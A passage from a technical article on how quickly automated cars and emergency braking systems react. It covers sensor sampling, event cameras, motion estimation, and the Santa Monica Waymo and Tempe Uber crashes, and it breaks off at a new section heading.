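Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, the American rule on automatic emergency braking adopted in 2024, sets outcomes that a new car must achieve on a test track and prescribes no reaction time. The car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly. The system must also brake for vehicles at up to 145 km/h and for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h, including in the dark. As adopted, the standard applies to nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. The carmakers' trade association challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025.

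### Why production systems respond late

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the vehicle ahead, has been on sale for decades and reads its radar many times a second. Yet *Response Time and Time Headway of an Adaptive Cruise Control* (Makridis et al., 2020) reports response times of about 0.8 to 1.2 s in road tests. That is no quicker than an alert person, and several times the delay expected from the computer.

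Much of the difference comes from how such a system is designed to drive. Suppose the controller sets the car's acceleration to a constant k times the difference between the leader's speed and its own. If the leader slows steadily at a rate b, the follower eventually slows at the same rate, but only once the speed difference has grown to b/k. Its speed therefore trails the leader's by 1/k seconds. With k at 1 per second, the lag is one second even if sensing and computing take no time. A larger k would shorten the lag, but passengers would feel more of the leader's small speed changes and more of the errors in the radar's speed readings. Real controllers also respond to the gap, which complicates their behaviour, but the trade-off remains.

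Designers delay automatic emergency braking until the driver is running out of other ways to avoid a crash. A driver who is about to change lanes may head straight for a stopped car for some time, and braking then would be a nuisance and could cause a rear-end crash.

As calculated in the previous section, moving 2 m sideways takes 1.3 s at any speed. At 50 km/h, a stop at 7 m/s² has to begin 1.0 s before the car would reach the obstacle. A system that waits until a swerve is no longer possible therefore has about 0.3 s to confirm the obstacle and build up brake pressure. Above roughly 64 km/h it has no time left, because braking has to begin before the last chance to swerve. At 80 km/h braking has to begin 1.6 s before impact, so a car that passes the American test must brake while the driver could still steer around the obstacle.

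An emergency braking system that has a stopped car in view for three seconds may take two seconds to respond, even if its computing delay is only a tenth of a second. A response time measured from the obstacle's first appearance would include the time the designers make the system wait before braking, as well as the delay in the electronics.

### The collision in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran in front of it, and the crash has become the best-known comparison between a machine's reaction and a person's. Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and cites a "peer-reviewed model" in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

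Federal documents confirm only the first of these speeds. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no speed at contact. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the US vehicle-safety regulator's own investigation, gives no speeds. The 6 mph and 14 mph figures come from the company.

If both brake equally hard, the three speeds are enough to estimate how much later the imagined human reacted. At 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 m and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 m. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 m later than the machine, a distance a car covers in 0.3 s at 17 mph.

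Waymo does not name the model in its statement, but its published benchmark for an attentive driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". NIEON calculates when such a driver would respond from how quickly the scene departs from what the driver expected, whereas Regulation 157 uses a fixed reaction time. In Waymo's 2022 reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, the NIEON driver would have prevented 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software 75%.

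The 14 mph figure is a demanding test of the car's reflexes. If the car's total delay was 0.3 s, it was about 5.9 m from the point of impact when the child came into view, and the attentive human began to slow after 0.6 s. A car that did not brake would have covered the 5.9 m in 0.78 s. Johansson and Rumar's median surprised driver, who reacted in 0.9 s, and Regulation 157's first simulated driver would not have braked by then, so both would have hit the child at 17 mph.

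However, the model assumes that the human arrives at the same speed as the Waymo, and that assumption matters more than reaction time. For 5.9 m of visibility and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the highest-safe-speed formula from the previous section gives 16 mph for a car with a delay of 0.3 s and 10 or 11 mph for a person with a delay of 0.9 s. The person would thus have avoided hitting the child by approaching 6 mph slower.

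A slower car would also have arrived later, which might have given the child time to get clear. The child came from the queue of vehicles in the oncoming lane, on the Waymo's left, and the NTSB puts the contact near the car's right headlight, so the child had almost crossed in front of the car. At a running speed of 3 m/s, another 0.2 seconds would probably have been enough.

Koopman told Axios that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off, or would have taken another route. *Better Than Whom?*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, explains that such a driver slows down, anticipating that a child may run out. This depends on judging the setting, which a faster camera does not help with.

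The setting offered plenty of cues for prediction, including the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles listed in the NHTSA notice. The Waymo was also well within the 25 mph speed limit where it hit the child, though a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. By the same arithmetic, a car that had kept to 15 mph for those extra 12 m would have stopped just short of the child.

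Many real drivers are less careful than Koopman's. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes a researcher who points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, while many people do not. A driver doing 25 mph would have reached the child in about half a second, before most people can brake. So the Waymo very likely did better than a typical driver would have at 25 mph, but probably worse than a cautious driver who slowed down in advance.

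NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the agency, wants Waymo to release its video, partly to see what the child was doing before stepping out. The agency has asked Waymo for video from the 30 seconds before contact, as well as the car's planned path and the paths its software predicted for the people and vehicles around it, according to the questions reproduced in Waymo's reply.

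## Sensor sampling rates and what happens between samples

Part of a car's total delay is the wait for a sensor to take its next reading. This wait is short, but in Santa Monica the car would have stopped before reaching the child if the brakes had acted only 0.07 s sooner.

Cameras in driver-assistance systems take 30 to 45 pictures a second, or one every 22 to 33 ms, according to *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (Gehrig and Scaramuzza, 2024). Sony Semiconductor Solutions (2023) gives 40 to 45 pictures a second for its 17-megapixel chip for automated driving. Rotating lidars usually turn 10 or 20 times a second, and car radars typically finish a measurement every 50 to 75 ms. Research cars can sample more slowly. The car in *Toward Deep Representation Learning for Event-Enhanced Visual Autonomous Perception* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs both its camera and its lidars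 at 10 Hz.

If something comes into view at a random moment, the average wait for the next sample is half a sampling period, and the longest wait is one full period.

| Sampling rate | Typical sensor | Average wait | Longest wait | Distance per sample at 50 km/h | Distance per sample at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | Rotating lidar | 50 ms | 100 ms | 1.39 m | 3.33 m |
| 20 Hz | Faster lidar or radar | 25 ms | 50 ms | 0.69 m | 1.67 m |
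| 30 Hz | Ordinary car camera | 17 ms | 33 ms | 0.46 m | 1.11 m |
| 45 Hz | Faster car camera | 11 ms | 22 ms | 0.31 m | 0.74 m |

These waits hardly matter at long range. Waymo (2024) gives a range of up to 500 m for its 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, and a car at 120 km/h takes 15 s to cover that distance. The waits matter when something appears close by. If only a 10 Hz sensor covered the gap between two parked vehicles, it would first detect a child stepping out 0 to 100 ms later, depending on the moment in its cycle. That variation alone is larger than the 0.07 s in Santa Monica. Overlapping sensors shorten the wait, because the car can respond to whichever takes a reading first.

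### Exposure, readout and sweep

Each sample also takes time to capture. A camera chip collects light during an exposure. The camera on Li and colleagues' car automatically sets the exposure time between 1 and 20 ms. Something that appears near the end of the exposure leaves only a faint trace, so software may not detect it until the next picture. Because light arrives throughout the exposure, Gehrig and Scaramuzza use its midpoint as the picture's timestamp.

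Most camera chips read out the picture one row at a time, as Park, Kim and Ko (2026) explain in *Hybrid Event–Frame Sensing for Human-Perceptual Imaging and Machine Vision*. If the readout takes 20 ms, a car crossing the view at 50 km/h moves 28 cm between the first row and the last. Upright objects therefore appear to lean in the picture, most visibly when they are close and fill many rows. Chips with a global shutter avoid this by exposing all rows at once.

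A rotating lidar spreads its measurements over a whole turn. At 10 turns a second the beam sweeps through 3.6° every millisecond, and a car at 120 km/h moves 3.3 m before the beam comes round again. Software can correct each point for this movement because the car measures its own speed accurately. It cannot do the same for other vehicles until it has estimated their speeds. A lorry passing at a relative speed of 50 km/h moves 1.4 m during one turn. If it lies across the direction where each turn starts and ends, the scan shows the parts on either side displaced by that distance.

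Sony's chip helps match camera images to lidar scans. It reads the image sideways, as the lidar beam scans, instead of from top to bottom like ordinary chips, so the camera and the lidar can record each part of the scene at nearly the same time.

### Blur and flicker

Anything that moves during a camera's exposure is smeared in the image. The camera on Li and colleagues' car spreads a view of about 45° over 1,920 pixels, so a person running across the road 20 m away appears about 57 pixels wide. At 12 km/h, the runner moves 6.7 cm during a 20 ms exposure, which smears their outline over about 8 pixels. A 1 ms exposure reduces the smear to less than half a pixel. The car's own turning can cause more smearing. At 20° a second, a typical rate for a turn at a junction, a 20 ms exposure smears the middle of the image by 16 pixels, however far away the objects are.

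A short exposure lets in less light. The amount of light that arrives varies randomly, and this variation grows only with the square root of the total, so a picture with a twentieth of the light is about 4.5 times as noisy relative to its brightness. Amplifying the signal amplifies the noise too. Cameras therefore need long exposures at night, so blur is worst when people are also hardest to see.

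Many LED traffic lights and signs flash too fast for people to notice, and a camera can miss the flashes. Suppose a lamp flashes 100 times a second and is lit for 3 ms of each 10 ms cycle. In bright sunshine the camera may expose for only 1 ms, so it catches the light only if the exposure begins within a particular 4 ms of each cycle. At 30 pictures a second, the lamp is dark in one or two of every three pictures. At 25 pictures a second, exactly four cycles pass between pictures, so the lamp is lit in every picture or in none until the lamp's and camera's clocks drift apart. A red light could therefore seem to be off for some time.

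An exposure of 10 ms or more always includes a full flash, but it adds blur and, in sunshine, can turn the rest of the picture white. Sony's chip deals with this through a special pixel structure and exposure method, but these reduce the range of brightness it can record in one picture from 130 dB (about 3 million to 1) to 106 dB (about 200,000 to 1). A wide range matters at tunnel exits, where one picture has to show both the dark wall and the daylight outside.

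### Sensors that sample at different moments

If a camera and a lidar take their readings 50 ms apart and the software treats them as simultaneous, the two measured positions of an object differ by its speed relative to the car times 50 ms. The last column shows the error that remains after the software corrects for the car's own movement.

| Object | Error after 50 ms | Error left after correcting for the car's own movement |
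|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s, car stationary | 7.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Cyclist crossing at 5 m/s, car stationary | 25 cm | 25 cm |
| Parked vehicle, car at 50 km/h | 69 cm | 0 |
| Parked vehicle, car at 120 km/h | 1.67 m | 0 |
| Oncoming vehicle, both at 50 km/h | 1.39 m | 69 cm |

An error of this size can make one vehicle look like two, or place it somewhere it never was. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a detection network performed worse when wrong clock readings led the software to pair camera and lidar data from different moments. A trigger signal shared by both sensors removes most of the timing difference. Gehrig and Scaramuzza used a shared trigger and measured an average error of about 78 millionths of a second.

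A common trigger does not fully solve the problem for a rotating lidar, because the beam reaches different objects at different times. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset for cars that share sensor data, compares ways of matching lidar scans to camera images. With timestamp matching, the lidar and camera outlines overlapped by at least half for 39% of objects. Allowing for the sweep raised this to 58%, and calculating a separate time for each object and shifting its points to the moment of the nearest image raised it to 59%. The outlines' centres were still about 50 pixels apart on average, down from 62 with timestamp matching, so timing was probably only part of the mismatch.

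### What a faster camera costs

Running a camera at 300 frames a second instead of 30 would cut the average wait for the next frame from 17 ms to under 2 ms. If the total delay is 0.3 s, this shortens it by 5%. A car at 50 km/h would stop 21 cm sooner, and its highest safe speed would rise by about 0.4 km/h.

Raising a camera's rate from 30 to 300 pictures a second would limit each exposure to 3.3 ms, which leaves pictures dark and noisy at night, and would produce ten times as much data. Waymo's newest cameras use a 17-megapixel chip (Waymo, 2026). At 12 bits per pixel and 45 pictures a second, a chip of that size would produce 9.4 gigabits a second. Gehrig and Scaramuzza report that driverless cars already collect up to 11 terabytes an hour.

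Each picture takes as much computing at a high sampling rate as at a low one. If a camera takes 300 pictures a second and the computer can process only 30, the computer has to skip nine out of ten, and the only benefit is that the pictures it processes are slightly more recent.

A higher frame rate helps more when software must wait for several frames to confirm a detection. For people or vehicles that are half hidden or badly lit, Gehrig and Scaramuzza put this wait at 0.1 to 0.5 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 6.9 m. Five frames span 133 ms at 30 Hz and 13 ms at 300 Hz. But frames taken 3 ms apart are almost identical, so five of them add less evidence than five taken at 30 Hz, and they show little about an object's speed.

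Aiming a sensor at the right place can speed up detection without producing more data. *CARE* (2026) tests this in simulation with a lidar limited to a tenth of its usual points. In one scene, a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked vehicle. When a camera directed the lidar towards new objects, the car detected the pedestrian about 15 m away, braked in every run and stayed at least 5.7 m clear. When the lidar relied on where objects had been before, the car detected the pedestrian at 11.9 m and braked in only three of five runs, though it never hit anyone. The simulator supplied the camera's detections, so a real camera would probably do less well. The advantage remained despite a delay of two camera frames and the loss of up to 40% of the detections.

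### How an event camera works

Each pixel of an event camera works independently and stores the brightness at which it last sent a signal. It compares the present brightness I with this stored value I_ref, and sends an event when

ln I − ln I_ref ≥ C_on or ln I − ln I_ref ≤ −C_off

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and C_on and C_off are thresholds. Each event contains the pixel's position, the time to the nearest microsecond, and whether the brightness rose or fell. The pixel then stores the new brightness as the reference for its next event. Because of the logarithm, the pixel responds to relative changes in brightness. With both thresholds at 0.2, it sends an event when the light rises by 22% or falls by 18%, whether in sunshine or at dusk.

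When a runner in a dark coat crosses in front of a bright wall at 12 km/h, 20 m from the event camera that Gehrig and Scaramuzza used, the front edge of the coat moves by one pixel about every 10 ms. If the coat reflects a fifth as much light as the wall and the contrast threshold is 0.2, a pixel sends ln 5 / 0.2 = 8 events as the edge crosses it, the first after about 2 ms. The other pixels along the edge do the same, and the pixels behind the runner send events of the opposite sign as the wall reappears. Each event has a very precise time, but software needs enough events to recognise a person, so detection still takes some milliseconds of movement.

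The amount of data an event camera produces depends on how much changes in the scene. On a stationary car facing an empty street, it produces very little. Once the car drives, edges in view move across the chip and trigger events, but an object that keeps the same position in the view, such as a car ahead at constant distance, triggers almost none. Event cameras also do not record colour as an ordinary camera does, and Park and colleagues list noise and differences between pixels' thresholds among their other weaknesses. For these reasons they recommend combining the two types of camera.

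In *HAPQ*, Li and Wu (2026) point out that the advantage shrinks when software gathers events into dense, picture-like blocks and processes them in the usual way. They instead designed a detector for a small programmable chip, and it runs on 0.63 watts.

### The test against extrapolation

Gehrig and Scaramuzza paired an event camera with an ordinary camera that takes 20 pictures a second. A conventional neural network finds the objects in each picture and passes its intermediate results to a second network. The second network treats every event as a point and links it to up to 16 others nearby in position and time. When a new event arrives, it recalculates only the parts that the event affects, then adjusts the object positions found in the picture. This gives the car new detections during the 50 ms before the next picture.

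Accuracy here is mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds objects, avoids false alarms and draws boxes that fit closely. A detector that used only pictures, and left every object where the last picture showed it, lost 10.8 points by the end of the 50 ms. When it extrapolated the objects' motion linearly, it lost 6.4 points. The detector that used both cameras scored 0.7 points higher at the end than at the start, because the events added information.

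The test used a simple extrapolation. It matched each object to the best-overlapping object of the same class in the previous picture, then assumed that its position and size would keep changing at the same rate. If x₁ and x₂ are the positions in the two pictures, the forecast for one period later is 2x₂ − x₁, and its random error is √5, or about 2.2, times that of a single box. Software that tracks an object over many pictures would reduce this error, but the study did not include it, so the 6.4 points may overstate what a production car would lose. The score is also strict, since it averages over several thresholds for how well a box must fit. A box 20 pixels wide that is 2 pixels out of place overlaps the correct one by only 82%, although the difference might not affect a planner's decisions.

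The pair registers a change after about 0.2 ms, which converts to 5,000 pictures a second for an ordinary camera. A camera that fast would produce 111 times as much data as one taking 45 pictures a second, while the pair produces only 4% more than the slower camera. The fastest ordinary camera in the accuracy comparison took 120 pictures a second and lost only 0.7 points between pictures. The pair beat it by 0.2 points with 41% of the data, so the gain over a 120 Hz camera is mainly in data volume.

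The University of Zurich's *Bio-Inspired Cameras and AI Help Drivers Detect Pedestrians and Obstacles Faster* describes the result as detection 100 times faster than with current car cameras. That is roughly the ratio of the gaps between readings, 22 ms to 0.2 ms. The rest of the chain takes as long as before. Events take up to 4 to 6 ms to reach the computer when little is moving, and the fastest version of the detector took 9.6 ms to run. In a car with a total delay of 0.3 s, eliminating the wait for a 45 Hz image would shorten the worst-case delay by about 7%.

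For moments between pictures, the test scored only objects that were present in both the picture before and the picture after. Extrapolation can estimate where these objects are because they were already visible, but about 30% of the pictures in the dataset contain an object that appears or disappears. Gehrig and Scaramuzza tested these objects separately. Pictures combined with events scored 37.2 points and pictures with extrapolation scored 33.8, so events helped, but by less than the dramatic examples suggest.

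These tests all used recordings, so the detector never braked or steered, and delays in transporting the data did not affect the results. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a car with an event camera would avoid more collisions. Gehrig and Scaramuzza did simulate timing errors of up to 20 ms between the two cameras, which lowered the score by at most half a point. The test shows that measuring beats simple extrapolation, but only over 50 ms, and the result does not apply to forecasts of what a pedestrian will do in the next three seconds.

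### Work since the study

Later detectors are much more accurate on the same recordings. *FlexEvent* (2024) raised the score from 41.9 to 59.5, but lost 13 points at 180 detections a second instead of 20, because each detection then used only 5.6 ms of events. *RGB-Event Object Detection Across Operating Frequencies* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) largely solved this problem. Its detector weights the picture and the events separately for each part of the view, and uses the picture at full resolution. It scores 63.2 overall and 61.3 at 180 Hz. Pedestrians remain harder to detect than cars, with scores of 49 and 78.

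The 180 Hz figure refers to how much data the detector receives for each decision. The detector takes 22 ms per decision on a workstation graphics processor, or about 45 decisions a second if it makes them one at a time. Reusing the results from each picture would save some of this computation. Shi and colleagues leave the smaller computers that fit in cars to future research.

*Frequency-Adaptive Low-Latency Object Detection Using Events and Frames* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that combines event-camera data with camera frames arriving at a different rate. When the camera slowed from 25 to 2.5 frames a second, the detector's accuracy fell by 1.2 points, while that of earlier detectors fell by 9 to 12.

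Li and colleagues came closer to what emergency braking needs. They used event-camera data to estimate the time to collision with vehicles ahead 200 times a second, on a small computer of the kind used on robots. They also recorded 4.8 hours of driving to train such systems. Their definition of time to collision assumes that relative motion stays constant, so even these fast estimates involve extrapolation.

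Closed-loop tests with event cameras have mostly involved machines smaller than cars. The 2026 survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* describes a network that learned to dodge obstacles in simulation and then dodged them on a real drone without further training. In *Human-Robot Navigation using Event-based Cameras and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated robot with an event camera navigates corridors where a person walks at 0.7 m/s.

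For cars, a closed-loop test would probably begin in simulation, where an event camera is hard to imitate. An ordinary simulator computes the scene at intervals, but an event can happen at any moment between them. *Events as Roots* (2026) uses scenes reconstructed from driving data, in which brightness is a smooth function of time, and solves for the moment when each pixel crosses its threshold, to within a set error tolerance. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) examines how much the event camera built into CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, differs from real ones for detecting traffic.

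## How long it takes to measure speed and acceleration

A faster sensor detects an object sooner, but the car also has to estimate how the object is moving. Cameras and ordinary lidars measure only where things are, so software calculates speed from the change in position and acceleration from the change in speed. Every measured position contains some error, and over a short interval this error can be larger than the object's movement.

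If a sensor measures the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of σ = 0.1 m, a speed calculated from two readings a time Δt apart has an error of √2·σ/Δt. That is 1.4 m/s for readings 0.1 s apart and 14 m/s for readings 10 ms apart. Acceleration needs three readings, and its error is √6·σ/Δt². *Synchrony Vision*, which describes a system for tracking people's movements on video, puts the factor √6/Δt² at about 2,200 for a 30 Hz camera. A position error of 0.1 m then becomes an acceleration error of 220 m/s², more than 20 times the hardest braking on a dry road. Calculating from consecutive readings gives larger errors at higher sampling rates, so software has to combine many readings.

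### The time a measurement takes

The standard way to combine them is least squares, which finds the line or curve with the smallest total squared distance from the readings. For speed, the software fits a straight line through N positions. If each error is independent of the others, the variance of the line's slope (the square of its typical error) is σ² divided by the sum of (t_i − t̄)², where t_i are the times of the readings and t̄ is their average. For evenly spaced readings this sum is Δt²N(N² − 1)/12, which gives

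Var(v) = 12σ² / (Δt² N(N² − 1))

For acceleration, the software fits the curve x = A + Bt + ½at². Only the part of t² that a straight line cannot reproduce helps to determine a. The squares of that part add up to Δt⁴N(N² − 1)(N² − 4)/180, and the ½ in front of a multiplies the variance by four:

Var(a) = 720σ² / (Δt⁴ N(N² − 1)(N² − 4))

With many readings, N is roughly the sampling rate f times the measuring time T, and the formulas simplify to

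Var(v) ≈ 12σ² / (f T³) and Var(a) ≈ 720σ² / (f T⁵)

*A new approach to single-tone frequency estimation* (2019) derives the same expression for the slope of a signal's phase over time. The sampling rate enters to the first power, while the measurement time enters to the third power for speed and the fifth for acceleration. For a given accuracy, the time needed therefore shrinks with the cube root of the sampling rate for speed and with the fifth root for acceleration. A sensor that samples ten times as fast measures speed 2.2 times as fast and acceleration 1.6 times as fast.

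The table uses the exact formulas with σ = 0.1 m.

| Sampling rate | Speed of the car ahead to 0.5 m/s | Acceleration of the car ahead to 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 0.30 s (4 readings) | 0.90 s (10 readings) |
| 100 Hz | 0.16 s (17 readings) | 0.59 s (60 readings) |
| 1,000 Hz | 0.08 s (79 readings) | 0.37 s (373 readings) |

Acceleration takes a long time to measure because it barely changes an object's position at first. If the car ahead brakes at 1 m/s², after 0.1 s it is only 5 mm behind where it would have been at constant speed.

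The example assumes that the software has no earlier information about the other car. If it has already tracked the car for a while at a steady speed, it only has to detect a change from that motion, which in the best case halves the time, to about 0.5 s at 10 Hz and 0.2 s at 1,000 Hz. An emergency stop is also easier to recognise than gentle braking. Measuring acceleration with an error of 3 m/s² is enough to tell braking at 8 m/s² from steady driving, and takes about two-thirds as long as measuring it with an error of 1 m/s².

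A faster sensor still seems worth having. The top and bottom rows of the acceleration column differ by 0.53 s, which is 18 m of following distance at 120 km/h. That saving assumes the errors are independent.

### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

Readings taken a millisecond apart often share their errors. For example, a lidar beam may hit the same sloping part of a bumper in each reading, or a neural network may draw its box two pixels too wide each time. A constant error cancels out when speed is calculated, but a slowly drifting error looks like real motion, and taking more readings during the drift does not remove it.

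*A general approach of least squares estimation and optimal filtering* (2013) gives the variance for noise of this kind. If the correlation between errors fades with a time constant of 50 ms, even an infinitely fast sensor does only about as well as one that takes 10 independent readings a second, and measuring acceleration to 1 m/s² takes about 0.9 s no matter how high the sampling rate is. A fit that allows for the correlation can do somewhat better, but Lenoir et al. found the gain rather small for their accelerometer, which is meant for spacecraft (*Unbiased acceleration measurements with an electrostatic accelerometer on a rotating platform*, 2011).

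Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo (2026, *Does a Higher Frame Rate Improve the Measurement of g?*) filmed a ball falling 2 m ten times at 120 pictures a second. They fitted the same kind of curve to its positions, then repeated the fit with fewer of the pictures to get lower frame rates. The measured accelerations scattered by 0.34 m/s² at 10 pictures a second, 0.38 m/s² at 30 and 0.22 m/s² at 120. If independent errors in the pictures had been the only source of scatter, it would have shrunk about threefold between 10 and 120 pictures a second. Some of it probably came from differences between the drops, which no frame rate removes. Ten drops are too few to establish the trend, since the scatter was slightly worse at 30 pictures a second than at 10. The average result was also further from the true value at 120 pictures a second than at 10.

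### Sensors that measure speed directly

Radar avoids part of the wait because waves reflected from an approaching object return at a higher frequency. This Doppler shift equals 2v/λ, where v is the closing speed and λ the wavelength. At 77 GHz, a frequency that car radars use, a closing speed of 10 m/s shifts the frequency by about 5 kHz. To separate two speeds that differ by Δv, the radar must observe the wave for λ/(2Δv).

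The radar on Mandaokar and Rinner's ball-dodging drone observes for 6.6 ms per reading, long enough to distinguish speeds 0.3 m/s apart, so its tracking software has a speed from the first reading. The radar's settings limit it to speeds of up to about 16 m/s, but two cars driving towards each other at 50 km/h each close at 28 m/s. A car radar therefore needs shorter gaps between its pulses.

Some newer lidars measure speed in the same way. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar that continuously changes the frequency of its laser and compares the returning light with a copy of the outgoing light, which gives both distance and closing speed for every point in a single sweep. Adding these speeds to one sweep raised a standard detection network's score for moving cars more than 200 m away from 33 to 67 out of 100. One sweep with speeds was as accurate as five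 sweeps without them, so the network needs 100 ms of data on a newly visible object instead of 500 ms. A car at 60 mph travels about 11 m in the 400 ms between the two.

All but one of the researchers work for Aeva, which makes the lidar, but other results also support the principle. *Balancing Act* (2025) describes earlier work in which such lidars measured a vehicle's own motion without the usual step of matching one scan to the next.

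Measuring speed directly also makes acceleration quicker to measure, because the software only has to fit a straight line to the speeds. If each speed is accurate to 0.1 m/s, three readings at 10 Hz determine the acceleration to better than 1 m/s² in 0.2 s. With positions accurate to 0.1 m, the same result takes 0.9 s at that sampling rate.

The Doppler shift measures only motion along the line of sight. In an example from Narasimhan and colleagues, a bus drives past the lidar, which measures its front as moving away and its rear as approaching, while the points in the middle have no measurable speed. A pedestrian crossing the road at 1.4 m/s, 40 m ahead and 3 m to one side of the car's path, moves at only 0.1 m/s along the line of sight. Software still has to work out the crossing speed from successive positions.

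### Brake lights and better distances

Brake lights come on when the driver presses the pedal, before the car has slowed measurably, and a camera can detect them in one or two frames. They do not show how hard the car is braking, since a light touch and an emergency stop usually switch on the same lamps. The camera can also miss lamps that flicker.

Reducing the distance error helps more than raising the sampling rate by the same factor, because the variance is proportional to σ² but only to 1/f. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore reduces the variance as much as a hundredfold increase in rate. With an error of 1 cm instead of 10 cm, a 10 Hz sensor needs only four readings, over 0.3 s, to measure the acceleration to 1 m/s².

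Single cameras are particularly poor at measuring distance. *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, by Stein, Mano and Shashua, describes an adaptive cruise control that uses one camera and analyzes how the geometry of the image limits its accuracy. A camera can estimate the distance to a car from the car's width in the image, but that width shrinks with distance, so the same error in pixels causes a larger error in distance. For a camera with a 45° field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, an error of half a pixel in the car's width gives a distance error of 0.3 m at 50 m and 1.2 m at 100 m. At 30 pictures a second, measuring the car's acceleration to within 1 m/s² takes about 1.2 s at 50 m and 2 s at 100 m, even if the errors are independent from one picture to the next.

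### Waiting for confirmation

Detectors sometimes report objects that are not there, so tracking software usually waits for several detections in a row, or a set number within the last few readings, to confirm that an object exists before letting it trigger the brakes.

Suppose a 30 Hz detector wrongly reports an obstacle in the car's path in 1% of its frames. If the car braked for every report, it would brake needlessly about every 3 s. If the software required three reports in a row and the mistakes were independent, this would happen about once in nine hours of driving, and with five in a row about once in eleven years of driving. The third frame arrives 67 ms after the first, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled 0.9 m. The fifth arrives after 133 ms, or 1.9 m.

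The delay grows when the detector also misses real objects. If it finds a pedestrian in 80% of pictures, three detections in a row take 4.8 pictures on average, and five in a row take about ten, or a third of a second at 30 pictures per second. False reports are also not independent from one picture to the next, since a cloud of steam or a reflection on a wet road can cause them in many pictures in a row.

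Mandaokar and Rinner's drone accepts an object after a single detection. This is acceptable because the drone ignores everything moving slower than 1 m/s, including slow walkers, and an unnecessary dodge does little harm in open air. But a car has to respond to people standing still, and a needless emergency stop can cause a crash behind it.

### The crash in Tempe

Software can fail to use motion that a car's sensors have measured, as it did in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road with street lighting, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's records, which show no sensor failures.

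| Time before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object (lidar) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between nowhere and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere |
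| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) and was roughly 110 m away when the radar detected her. Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross between junctions, but only from speeds measured while it continually classified the object as a pedestrian, which it never did with her.

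One second of lidar readings at 10 Hz, each accurate to 0.1 m, is enough to measure a crossing speed to within 0.1 m/s, according to the speed formula. By 4.2 s before impact, the lidar had been detecting the pedestrian for one second. If the software had kept her past positions and extrapolated her motion, it could have predicted that she would walk into the car's lane.

The car also had enough time to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and the deceleration could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 s without braking. A decision to brake 3 s before impact would have been early enough, even with a further delay of 0.3 s.

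The software recognised the emergency 1.2 s before impact, then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. Uber called this pause "action suppression". The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Other drivers had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although cars get hit from behind for many reasons.

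At the end of the second, the software calculated that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. Police estimated that the car could have braked at 0.92 g at the crash site. At that deceleration, with a delay of 0.3 s, it would have hit her at about 20 mph if it had begun its emergency response 1.2 s before impact.

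The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies.

Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when the label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second pause. It then ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash, so the readings and the sampling rate were the same. In that simulation, the software recognised a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original impact, and began to brake more than 4 s before it, early enough to avoid hitting her. Uber ran the test itself. It had also made other changes, so the result does not show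 which change mattered most.

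## Computing delay from sensor reading to driving command

A deliberately programmed pause delayed Uber's test car by one second. Software without such a pause still takes time to turn a sensor reading into a driving command. On Yu and colleagues' shuttles, this computing delay makes up 88% of the time between sensing an event and the vehicle's first response.

### Where the time goes

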